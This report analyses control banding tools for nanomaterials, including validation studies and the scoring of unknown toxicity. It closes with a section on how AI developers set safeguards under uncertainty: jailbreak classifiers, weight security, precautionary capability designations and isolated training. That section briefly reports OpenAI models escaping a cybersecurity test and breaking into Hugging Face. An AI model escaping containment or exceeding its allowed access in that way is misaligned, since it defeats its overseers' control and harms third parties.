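Zalk, Paik and Chase describe their data as an independent validation. The third-party sampling partly justifies this, but all three worked at Livermore, and two had developed the tool. Zalk and colleagues end their slides by calling it a gold standard for research laboratories and answering "Yes!" to whether control banding can be better than traditional occupational hygiene. The measurements may be sound, but somebody with less at stake should repeat them, preferably in workplaces where equipment is less well maintained.

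### Measurements by other researchers

Two Portuguese studies come from outside the group that developed the tool. In the laser coating study, Sousa and colleagues counted particles during the tasks they scored. Sousa, Arezes and Silva (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Incidental Nanomaterials in Metal Additive Manufacturing*, did the same at an organization that prints steel parts by melting powder with a laser. In both studies, the particles were an unintended by-product of the process.

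| Task | Time in the tool | Risk level | Mean particles per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coating: background | – | – | 13,400 |
| Coating: filling the machine with powder | Under 30 minutes | RL3 | 16,400 and 16,700 |
| Coating: removing and cleaning the part | 1–4 hours | RL4 | 28,900 and 37,600 |
| Coating: removing leftover powder | 30–60 minutes | RL3 | 18,300 and 22,700 |
| Printing: background | – | – | 6,000 |
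| Printing: supervising the printer | Over 4 hours | RL4 | 12,600 |
| Printing: removing and brushing the part | Under 30 minutes | RL3 | 12,700 |
| Printing: removing and sieving powder | Under 30 minutes | RL3 | 11,100 |

The paired figures for coating are for the two metal powders. In that study, cleaning had both the highest risk level from the tool and the highest counter readings, and Sousa and colleagues call the results consistent. The match is partly luck, since the tool rated cleaning RL4 only because it took longest, whereas the counter readings were highest because the worker was inside the machine.

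At the steel printer, the two methods seem to disagree. The tool's advice for standing near the closed machine was to consult a specialist, yet the air there contained no more particles than during the cleaning. This surprised Sousa and colleagues, because researchers usually associate the highest risk with handling powder. But the tool's ranking is defensible, since the worker spent at least eight times as long beside the printer at about the same concentration, and wore a filter mask only for the short tasks. The highest momentary counts also came during printing, so Sousa and colleagues suspected that the closed chamber leaked.

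All the average concentrations at the printer were below 20,000 particles per cubic centimetre, a reference value that the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health recommends for dense nanoparticles over an eight-hour day. The tool's results of RL3 and RL4 may therefore have been stricter than necessary. However, the tool rates a task as if it had no controls, whereas the printer's enclosure and exhaust had already lowered the measured concentrations. Neither study installed the recommended control and measured again, so neither directly tests whether the tool's advice works.

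Sousa and colleagues also tried Stoffenmanager Nano on the printer. The tool gave all three tasks the highest priority and suggested some measures that were already in place and some that were impractical, such as wetting the powder. They then designed their own tool for accidental metal nanoparticles, which rated the supervision task RL1 and the other two RL3. They consider these results more realistic, but they developed the tool with this case in mind, so it needs testing on other cases.

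IOM reviewed control banding tools for nanomaterials and found little literature on how well they perform. It considered the tools useful for screening, but advised caution in using them to rank tasks by exposure.

### What a low reading means

A reading below an exposure limit is good evidence that workers are protected only if the limit is sound. Proposed limits for carbon nanotubes vary so widely that the same reading could be below one and above another. The chemists' untested powder has no limit, and the limit for its parent material may not apply to it.

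Comparing particle levels with the background avoids this problem, because the particles' toxicity doesn't matter if no extra ones reach the worker. But an instrument can miss a small release, especially in air that already contains many particles. The proposed limit for silver, for example, is below 1 microgram per cubic metre. One microgram of 10-nanometre spheres per cubic metre is about 180,000 particles per cubic centimetre, which any counter would detect. The same mass of 100-nanometre spheres is only about 180 particles per cubic centimetre. Nobody would notice that increase over the background of 13,400 in the coating workshop, though the test would be far more sensitive in a clean laboratory.

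Filter samples can identify the material, but a short task leaves little on the filter. "Not detected" means the amount was below what the laboratory could measure, which could still be too much if the material is very toxic.

### Workers' health

None of the studies above followed the workers' health. Livermore's programme for nanomaterials includes medical surveillance, but Zalk and colleagues give no results from it in their slides.

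General research on the health of nanomaterial workers cannot fill the gap. Gulumian, Verbeek and colleagues reviewed studies of health surveillance and found only very low quality evidence that surveillance programmes might detect harm from exposure at work. Most of the studies did not describe the material, type of exposure and biological markers consistently, so it is hard to link a change in a worker's blood or lungs to a particular nanomaterial.

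Better reporting would help, but control banding would still be hard to study. A study would need many workers with similar exposure, a record of which control each of them used, and a comparison group with different controls. A research laboratory may have only three people who handle a given powder for an hour a week, and they may switch to another powder within months. Cancer can take decades to appear, so if all three stayed healthy for ten years, that would be very little evidence that their glovebox had protected them.

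### The dispute over banding without measurements

Critics doubted control banding before anyone used it for nanomaterials, and Eastlake and colleagues summarize their main objections. Kromhout argued in 2002 that exposure varies over a work shift, and that an employer who installs controls without measuring exposure does not know accurately what workers breathe or which controls they need. This objection applies to any method that gives a task a single exposure band. A chemist may transfer powder cleanly on most days and spill some on another, but the task has the same band every day.

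Jones and Nicas tested COSHH Essentials in 2006 on two kinds of work, filling bags and cleaning metal parts with solvent vapour. They found that it did not always provide consistent or adequate margins of safety and too often led to insufficient control. They called for checks on installed equipment, either by monitoring the air or by measuring how much of the contaminant the ventilation captures. They also warned that such schemes might not adequately protect workers if employers used them in place of health-based exposure limits.

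Other tests of COSHH Essentials were more favourable. In one, its advice agreed with a certified hygienist's evaluation 65% of the time, a rate similar to the CB Nanotool's. A German team found that measured concentrations agreed reasonably well with predictions for solids and for medium quantities of solvent, but that small quantities of the more volatile solvents could produce concentrations above the predicted range. This should concern users of tools for nanomaterials, because the laboratories that use these tools typically handle small quantities.

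In one of their two answers to critics, supporters of control banding largely concede the critics' point by saying that the method was never meant to replace measurement. Eastlake and colleagues describe it as one part of a tiered strategy alongside monitoring and exposure limits, and Paik and colleagues write that any such tool needs frequent validation and checks on whether the controls it recommends work.

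A stronger view is that the tool is now reliable enough to use on its own. Zalk, Paik and Chase say that their results support using it to control exposure effectively when there are no air measurements. According to IOHA, Chase told the 2018 workshop that people could rely on it when exposure limits or toxicity data are lacking.

The bolder answer has some support for a laboratory much like Livermore, with small amounts of powder, well-maintained hoods and trained staff. That support does not extend to a small factory with an old extraction hood, because the tool recommends a type of equipment, and protection depends on how well the particular equipment works. The checks that Jones and Nicas call for are therefore still needed, even if the tool picks the right control band every time.

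### Checks after installing a control

Eastlake and colleagues recommend a written protocol for checking exposures and controls, with safety professionals, managers and workers' representatives all involved. For the three chemists and their glovebox, a sensible one would have these steps:

1. Test the equipment before any powder goes in. For a glovebox this means looking for leaks and damaged gloves and checking the exhaust filter. For a fume hood it means measuring the airflow and confirming that the hood captures air from the spot where people will work.
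2. Measure the background with the ventilation running, both before and after the task. Otherwise a passing truck or a nearby oven could look like a leak, or hide one.
3. During the task, count particles close to the source and in the worker's breathing zone, if possible with an instrument that sorts them by size. Include cleaning, waste handling and filter changes.
4. If the count rises, take a filter sample in the breathing zone and have a laboratory identify the particles. A counter cannot distinguish the new powder from ordinary dust.
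5. Repeat the measurements on other days and with other workers, since one session may miss the variation that Kromhout described.
6. Redo the banding when the amount, the process or the toxicity data change, and retest the equipment after repairs.

If particles of the powder turn up outside the glovebox, the chemists should stop and fix the leak, whatever the tool recommended. A clean result is a weaker reason to change anything, because it may only show that the glovebox works. Before moving to a fume hood, they would need to know how much powder the task releases inside the glovebox and how much of it the hood would capture. Livermore's hygienists were similarly cautious with the nanotubes, keeping the fume hood even though their samples suggested that general ventilation would be enough.

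## Deciding how much weight missing data should carry

The three chemists could confirm with clean air samples that their glovebox works, but they still wouldn't know whether they need it. That depends on how toxic the powder is, which nobody knows, so the decision depends on the points the tool gives for "unknown". The CB Nanotool's 75% is not based on evidence about how often untested materials prove harmful, but we can work out what a user would have to believe for 75% to be a fair estimate.

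### The odds behind the 75% rule

A yes/no factor, such as whether the nanomaterial causes cancer, adds *m* points to the score if the answer is "yes" and none if it is "no". If the probability of "yes" is *p*, the expected score after a conclusive test is *p* × *m*. The tool gives 0.75*m* while the answer is unknown, which equals the expected score only if *p* is 75%.

In version 2.0, each toxic effect of the nanomaterial is worth 6 points, and "unknown" scores 4.5.

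| User's probability that the effect exists | Expected score after a test | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | −3.9 |
| 50% | 3 | −1.5 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 5.4 | +0.9 |

Anyone who thinks harm is less than 75% likely, which probably includes most users, should therefore expect testing to lower the score. If each of the five toxic effects had a 75% chance, an untested nanomaterial would have almost four of them on average, and if the effects were independent, only about one material in a thousand would have none. Paik and colleagues note that researchers had identified very few nanomaterials as potential carcinogens, although little information was available.

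Scoring "unknown" at 75% of the maximum also implies different odds for different factors. Solubility scores either 5 or 10, so 7.5 points for "unknown" implies a 50% chance that the particles are insoluble. Surface reactivity scores 10 for high, 5 for medium or 0 for low, so 7.5 could reflect several sets of odds, including an even split between high and medium with no chance of low.

A user could reasonably want a safety margin above the expected score. If the user thinks the material has a 10% chance of causing each toxic effect, the margin is 3.9 points per effect, or 19.5 points for all five. A severity band is about 25 points wide, so this margin can easily determine which control is recommended.

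### When a test can only make the result stricter

Most users care about the control, which changes only when a score crosses from one band to another. Zabeo and colleagues (2019) point out that, in general, a model's very uncertain inputs can be irrelevant to the decision while less uncertain ones matter more. In the CB Nanotool, the value of a test depends on how close the current score is to the edge of its band.

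The table below gives two examples for the nanomaterial's cancer factor. Both users have a probability score of 75, which is in the "likely" band.

| Starting point | Severity now | If it does not cause cancer | If it causes cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 75, containment | 70.5, containment | 76.5, specialist advice |
| Parent material harmless, nothing else known | 52.5, containment | 48, fume hood | 54, containment |

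The user who knows nothing is at the upper edge of the high band. Even if this user is 95% sure that the powder does not cause cancer, paying for a test brings a 5% chance of a stricter control and no chance of a milder one. The user with the harmless parent material is near the lower edge, so the same test can only help.

If the first user tests for all five toxic effects and finds none, severity falls to 52.5, which still requires containment. One more favourable finding, such as that the parent material is no hazard to the skin, lowers it to 49.5 and allows a fume hood. If one of the five tests is positive, severity is 58.5, and the user needs a specialist only if four or five are positive. But a user who tests for one effect at a time and stops after a positive first result ends up at 76.5, which requires a specialist.

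Giving unknowns full points would remove this disincentive to test, because no finding could then raise the score. The disincentive would be worse if unknowns got no points, because a toxicity test could then never lower the score. Even with full points, if a worst-case default applies because data on several properties are missing, the first clean result may leave the material in the top band because of the remaining gaps.

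Scoring missing data gives a reason to test only to users who want to avoid stricter controls. Chemists who want to know whether their powder causes cancer have a better reason. But some users do respond to the score, like the Livermore employee who looked for factors to adjust when a control was too expensive.

### A known carcinogen in the lowest severity band

A known carcinogen can score low even when no data are missing, which is a separate problem. For example, an insoluble, spherical particle of 41 to 100 nanometres still scores low when both it and its parent material are carcinogens, if the other answers are reassuring.

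| Factor | Pilot | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Insoluble | 10 | 10 |
| Nanomaterial causes cancer | 7.5 | 6 |
| Parent material causes cancer | 5 | 4 |
| Parent material's exposure limit, most lenient rating | 0 or 2.5 | 0 |
| All other factors | 0 | 0 |
| **Severity score** | **22.5 or 25** | **20** |

The pilot has two possible totals because its published ranges for the exposure limit differ. All the totals are in the low band, which requires general ventilation, or a fume hood if exposure is "probable". A wholly unknown material scores 75, so it needs containment if exposure is "likely" and a specialist if it is "probable".

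The example may be a little unfair, because a carcinogenic parent material will often have a strict exposure limit. In version 2.0, a limit below 10 micrograms per cubic metre would add 10 points and bring the severity score to 30, which is in the medium band. With "likely" exposure, the carcinogen would need a fume hood, which is still one level less strict than the control for the untested powder.

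Changing the 75% rule would not raise the carcinogen's score, since the example contains no unknowns. The score is low because the twelve questions with reassuring answers carry most of the 100 available points. Zalk and colleagues weighted the toxic effects equally on the grounds that any one of them is enough to justify a stricter exposure limit. By that reasoning, a material should not need several toxic effects to reach a high severity band.

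Arvidsson and colleagues caution about doing arithmetic with ranked levels, and they also object that such scales can hide very large differences. In version 2.0, for example, parent materials with limits of 5 and 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre both score 10, although the second limit is a hundred times stricter. They suggest that logarithmic scales, like the pH scale for acidity, could sometimes replace the ordinal scores.

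The developers answer that an expert must check the recommended control. That check should be enough for the carcinogen, because a competent hygienist who sees "yes" next to cancer will not accept general ventilation. At Livermore, a field hygienist and the laboratory's nanotechnology specialist completed the later assessments together. A small firm that uses control banding because it has no hygienist lacks this safeguard.

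### Letting the worst property decide

The alternative is to band a material by its single worst property, as ISO does. The ANSES tool puts a fibre that persists in the body in the highest hazard band unless an authority has already classified the material. At EPFL, Buitrago and colleagues assign H3, the top band, to any material with a component already classified as H3, because ions or molecules could leach from its surface. Lead perovskites are one example.

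Reassuring answers cannot offset a serious hazard under this rule, so the known carcinogen would get a high band. But one disputed classification can decide the result, and a material with five serious hazards may get the same band as a material with one.

The treatment of missing data also becomes more important. Suppose each of five toxic effects has a 50% chance of having been studied, independently of the others. If any unstudied effect puts a material in the top band, about 97% of materials will land there, even if all of them are harmless.

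A tool could combine the two methods by adding points as before and setting a minimum severity band for certain confirmed hazards. If the minimum for a known carcinogen were high severity, the particle in the example would need containment at "likely" exposure, just like the untested powder. Unknown answers would still receive partial points, so a new material would not automatically need a specialist. This seems better than either method alone and would add only one rule to the spreadsheet.

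### Reasons to count ignorance as a hazard

The main argument for precaution is that some harm is irreversible. A company can replace an unnecessary glovebox with a fume hood, but it cannot undo lung scarring or a cancer that appears decades after exposure. Buitrago and colleagues base their method partly on the precautionary principle and cite a 1996 American Public Health Association resolution that supports applying the principle to workplace chemicals when evidence is insufficient. Zalk and colleagues report that hygienists also prefer too much control to too little.

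Suppose, using invented figures, that a glovebox costs $20,000 more than a fume hood over its lifetime, and that preventing one case of serious lung disease is worth $5 million. The glovebox is worth buying if it reduces the chance of a case by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks harm is very unlikely could therefore still choose containment. On this view, the 75% rule provides a safety margin, so it doesn't need to be an accurate forecast.

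However, the same calculation makes general ventilation for the known carcinogen look much worse, because harm is more likely. Anyone who uses this calculation to defend the score for unknowns should also want a minimum band for confirmed hazards.

Treating missing data as a hazard can also push suppliers, who are best placed to test their products, to do so. If missing data lead to stricter controls, customers have a reason to prefer a supplier with a toxicity study. Otherwise, a supplier who tests a product and finds a problem is worse off than a competitor who never tested. Buitrago and colleagues report that in 2020 the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, also introduced explicit information requirements for companies that make nanomaterials.

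This argument is weaker for research laboratories. Three chemists who made their own powder have no supplier to put pressure on and cannot afford a cancer study. A score for missing data mainly gives them a reason to use better equipment, and only rarely to test the powder.

### What too much caution costs

Excessive controls add equipment expenses, slow the work, and take up specialists' time. Working through fixed gloves is slow and clumsy, and a specialist who reviews a harmless powder has less time for a dangerous one. *Development of a Control Banding Tool for Nanomaterials* (2012), by Riediker and colleagues, presents the ANSES tool, which offers one way to limit these burdens: if the recommended plan is impractical or too expensive, the user starts a full risk assessment. This is better than changing the answers entered into the tool until it recommends an affordable plan, but for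 an untested powder a full assessment may require the very data that are missing.

Precaution can also put unknown materials in the same band as dangerous ones, as ISO did with band E in the NIOSH comparison. The fourth of ANSES's five hazard bands covers "unknown health effects or serious hazard". Both kinds of material may need the same enclosure, but an employer with a known carcinogen should then look for a substitute and decide what medical monitoring workers need, whereas an employer with an unknown material should look for data. GoodNanoGuide separates the two groups but mistakenly gives some documented hazards milder controls than unknown materials.

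Precaution can also weaken the incentive to find out whether a material is toxic. Arvidsson and colleagues regard the results of screening methods as preliminary, pending more detailed assessment. But a company that has already bought a glovebox saves little by proving that it didn't need one, so the detailed assessment may never happen.

How serious these costs are depends on the workplace. A laboratory that handles 50 milligrams of a powder and already owns a glovebox can apply strict controls cheaply, and a long toxicity study would be out of proportion. A factory that makes tonnes of the same powder should also start with strict controls, but it has more workers at risk and pays more for unnecessary equipment. It therefore has much stronger reasons to fund the study, and should not leave the toxicity marked "unknown" on its form for years.

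### How toxicologists allow for missing data

Toxicologists faced this problem long before nanomaterials. To set a safe dose, they usually find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals and divide it by an uncertainty factor. *A Tractable Method for Measuring Nanomaterial Risk Using Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, Sheehan and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual factor as 100. By convention, this is the product of 10 for differences between animals and people and 10 for differences among people. If the highest dose without observed harm in animals is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the dose considered safe for people is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. The US Environmental Protection Agency can divide by up to another 10 when important studies are missing.

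This resembles ISO's rule for a nanomaterial with data only on the parent material. In COSHH Essentials, the target concentrations for dust fall tenfold from one hazard band to the next. Moving a nanomaterial one band above its parent is therefore roughly like adding an uncertainty factor of 10, and moving it two bands is like adding a factor of 100. This method is better than a score for "unknown" in that it keeps the allowance for ignorance visible as a separate step. But it needs a starting figure, which the chemists' powder may not have.

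The **threshold of toxicological concern** is a way to assess a substance without test data on it. Toxicologists take a large set of already tested chemicals, group them by structure, and set a daily intake for each group low enough that nearly all its chemicals would be harmless. The European Food Safety Authority uses 90 micrograms per person per day for the structural class of greatest concern, and 0.15 micrograms for substances that might damage DNA. An untested chemical has low priority for testing if people's intake of it is below the threshold for its group.

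A threshold of this kind is based on the measured toxicity of similar substances, which is a better basis than a percentage chosen for the results it gives. The European Food Safety Authority excludes nanomaterials from the method. Chemical structure alone does not capture the effects of size and shape, and there are far fewer well-tested nanomaterials to compare with. If enough nanomaterials were well tested, developers could replace the 75% rule with observed frequencies, such as the share of insoluble metal oxides that cause lung inflammation.

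US guidance for laboratories is simpler. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration attaches non-mandatory recommendations from the National Research Council to its laboratory standard. Under these recommendations, chemists should assume that any substance of unknown toxicity is toxic and that a mixture is more toxic than its most toxic component. This rules out treating an untested powder as harmless, but because "toxic" covers a wide range, chemists must still judge whether to use, for example, a fume hood or a glovebox.

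### Keeping uncertainty separate from hazard

All these methods produce a single limit, band or instruction, whereas a Bayesian model keeps a range of possible values, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities when data arrive. Murphy and colleagues built such a model for carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide. It links twelve properties, including particle size, solubility and surface coating, to toxicity and exposure. Where they didn't know enough about the coating, acidity or contamination, they gave every possibility equal probability, which for a yes/no question would mean 50% rather than 75%.

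The model divides the estimated concentration in air by the exposure limit. A result above 100% indicates a possible risk to health. Murphy and colleagues also report 90% confidence ranges, which are fairly wide because the data had only 39 to 55 rows per material, with many values missing. Results from a separate European database fell within the ranges, although this is more likely to happen when the ranges are wide.

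A range lets the user distinguish a material that is probably moderately harmful from one that could be either harmless or very dangerous, even if both have the same average estimate. The user can then decide how cautious to be, for instance by choosing a control adequate for the upper end of the range. The CB Nanotool's developers made that choice for the user when they set the 75% rule, and the user sees only the total.

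It is also possible to treat the CB Nanotool's own points in this way. According to Arvidsson and colleagues, Bates and colleagues did so in 2015 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different possible values for the uncertain inputs. For a simple case, the result can be worked out by hand. Suppose the three chemists learn that their parent material is harmless in every respect. The 75% rule then gives a severity score of 45, in the medium band. If each of the five unknown toxic effects has an independent 10% chance, and surface reactivity keeps its 7.5 points, the probabilities are:

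| Toxic effects the powder has | Severity | Band | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | Low | 59% |
| One to four | 28.5 to 46.5 | Medium | 41% |
| All five | 52.5 | High | 0.001% |

The chemists would probably still choose the fume hood for medium severity, since a 41% chance of needing it is too high to ignore. But they would know that the recommendation is a precaution and that the powder more likely than not belongs in the low band.

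The weakness is that somebody has to supply the 10%. Independence is also doubtful, because cancer and genetic damage often occur together. The model by Murphy and colleagues also relies on expert opinion for its structure, and it needs an exposure limit, which the chemists' powder lacks. It ranked titanium dioxide as the riskiest of the three materials, whereas the CB Nanotool gave carbon nanotubes the strictest control in the NIOSH comparison. The rankings need not match, because the model includes workplace concentrations, but the difference shows that treating uncertainty in a more sophisticated way does not settle which material needs the most protection. It is probably enough for a small laboratory to record the band and the reason for it, such as "E, causes cancer" or "E, no data".

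### Revising a band when data arrive

Zalk and colleagues designed the CB Nanotool so that users could replace each "unknown" as they learned more, and they expected the weights to change with new research. Revisions to EPFL's decision tree have gone in both directions. Buitrago and colleagues moved carbon black up from H1, the lowest band, to H2. Animal studies had provided sufficient evidence of cancer, and several other studies had found the nanoscale form more reactive and more toxic than the bulk form, although no study had linked carbon black to cancer in workers. They also now allow H1 for some inorganic particles with a stable, biocompatible coating. If the user lacks the data to show that a stable coating is biocompatible, the band of the core applies.

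The following rules would deal with most of the problems above.

| New information | Change to the band |
|---|---|
| A study confirms a serious hazard | Raise the band at once to the minimum for that hazard, whatever the other answers are |
| A study finds no harm | Replace only the answer that the study tested, and only if the study could have detected the harm |
| The data concern a different form of the material | Keep "unknown" unless there is evidence that the forms behave alike |
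| The parent material is harmless | Lower its part of the score, but leave the nanomaterial's toxic effects as "unknown" |
| No new data by the review date | Keep the control, and decide whether to test, change the material or accept the cost for another period |

The rule about different forms needs particular care. Buitrago and colleagues point out that metal left over from making carbon nanotubes can add to the damage the nanotubes cause, so a clean result for one supplier's purified product may not hold for another's. A coating that breaks down in the body exposes workers to the core, and a test of the coating alone would miss this.

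Users should also decide before testing which set of results would justify a milder control. Otherwise they may stop testing as soon as the score drops into a lower band, or avoid the one test that could raise it. For the three chemists, that could mean considering moving to a fume hood only after they have checked the parent material, the particles' shape and the dustiness. They should set the review date when they assign the band.

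## How AI developers set safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

AI developers also have to choose safeguards before they know how much harm a model can do. Tests may suggest but not prove that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. The largest developers have each written their own rules for this situation, known as safety frameworks, and largely judge their own models by them.

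The frameworks differ in detail, but the procedure is similar:

1. The developer names a domain in which a model could cause severe harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
2. In each domain it sets one or more **capability thresholds**, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply. OpenAI has two, High and Critical.
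3. Staff and outside experts test the model. They use prompting, tools and training to find out the most it can do, which developers call elicitation.
4. The developer applies the stronger safeguards if the model has reached the threshold, or if the tests cannot rule this out.

A developer makes a **precautionary designation** when it treats a model as having reached a capability threshold only because it could not rule this out. This is a limited worst-case default, because a model usually moves up one level in one domain, whereas an untested powder can go straight into ISO's top hazard band.

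The designation also changes the argument for releasing the model. The developer can argue that a model below the threshold is incapable of the harm in question, but the case for releasing a designated model depends on the safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and until May 2025 it released all its models under the second level, ASL-2. The threshold for ASL-3 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the time that it had to apply ASL-3 if a model reached this threshold or if it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The stricter safeguards could therefore be required without evidence that a model had reached the threshold.

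Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, but had improved on proxy tasks, which stand in for steps in making a weapon. At that point, Anthropic decided to apply the protections to its next leading model even if nobody had shown that they were necessary. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to misuse it. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

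Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4's improvements would significantly help a novice. It was confident only that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had also improved but was not near the threshold.

One of the two kinds of new safeguards was meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of harmful material in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger came from long, repeated assistance, so the company did not try to block single facts such as sarin's chemical formula. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks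 and aimed to fix each one within days or weeks.

Other safeguards protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run Claude without any classifiers. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights and limits on outgoing data that make it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed.

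Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it plans to maintain or improve them. It has also continued to test them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or beat all the bounty hunters combined, and Anthropic marked this goal as completed in October.

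None of this shows whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Even if nobody ever misused the model to make a weapon, the reason could be that the model was incapable of helping or that the classifiers worked. Chemists likewise can't tell from clean air outside a glovebox whether the material inside needed to be contained.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI activated the safeguards for High even though it conceded in the system card, its published report on the model's tests and safeguards, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

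When OpenAI released GPT-5 a few weeks after the product's launch, it treated the model's reasoning version as High too. It gave the same reason in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence. The original question was still unanswered, but the safeguards were already in place and OpenAI could extend them to the new model. Most precautionary designations will probably end without an answer too, because a new model will arrive before anyone has finished assessing the old one, and few people will have a reason to go back.

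In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological risks, calls the classification of ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence an example for other developers. It also praises the detailed system card and the testing by outside experts.

In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same approach to cybersecurity for the first time, treating its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The safeguards included automated monitoring and limiting some advanced cyber uses to vetted customers. Seven months later, OpenAI classified a successor as Critical. This makes the February decision look like sensible preparation, but it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High.

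### GPT-6 Astra

With GPT-6 Astra, evidence emerged to support the precaution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and cybersecurity. Based on these tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It told the public before the assessment was complete.

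On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI replaced the precautionary designation with an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company had gathered more evidence and run further tests, and now believed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

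OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while the question was still open. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives two reasons: the preliminary evidence on Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the extra protection came from the designation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

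The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent mainly guarded against people who might misuse or steal a finished model. A model with critical cyber abilities can also do damage while its developer is still training it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company now trains its leading models inside several layers of isolation, without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models test the isolation by trying to break out. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI has also paused some training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

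### How large a margin for uncertainty

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, which meant roughly that a model should be far enough below a threshold that scaling it up by a factor of six would not push it over. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not produce confident predictions of that kind. It dropped the number in October 2024.

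The requirements have since become less specific.

| Policy in force | Anthropic's approach to an uncertain result |
|---|---|
| From September 2023 | Keep a sixfold margin of scaling below the threshold |
| From October 2024 | Make the case that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, or apply the stronger safeguards |
| From February 2026 | Publish an assessment of the risk; a strong argument for safety is the recommended standard for the whole industry |

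Opus 4 came under the middle row. The text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied to it allowed the company to release a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The policy did not give a number for "sufficiently far".

Toxicologists can divide a dose by 100 because they have a measured dose, but Anthropic has only scores on proxy tasks, and nobody knows how those scores relate to a novice's chance of successfully making a weapon. A sixfold margin would therefore have been hard to justify, but dropping it removed the only part of the rule that an outsider could have checked.

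Anthropic's 2026 policy moves some of the uncertainty about dangerous capabilities into the thresholds. One threshold applies to AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets once it is plausible that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. A model can therefore reach this threshold without anyone having shown that it could carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects that a simple argument may be enough while the risk is only plausible, and that developers will need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

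Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, on eight claims with likelihoods stated in words. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. The claims give readers more to examine than a band or a level would, but two people can interpret "very unlikely" quite differently.

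Google DeepMind builds its safety margin into its tests by setting alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, but each company decides how large it should be. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit the Code and a similar Californian law, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

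### Who decides

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft each risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

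Anthropic requires an outside review when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot overrule the decision.

OpenAI's arrangements are less definite. Its Safety Advisory Group may review, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees, the company's determinations. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its assessment staff, the preparedness team, in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

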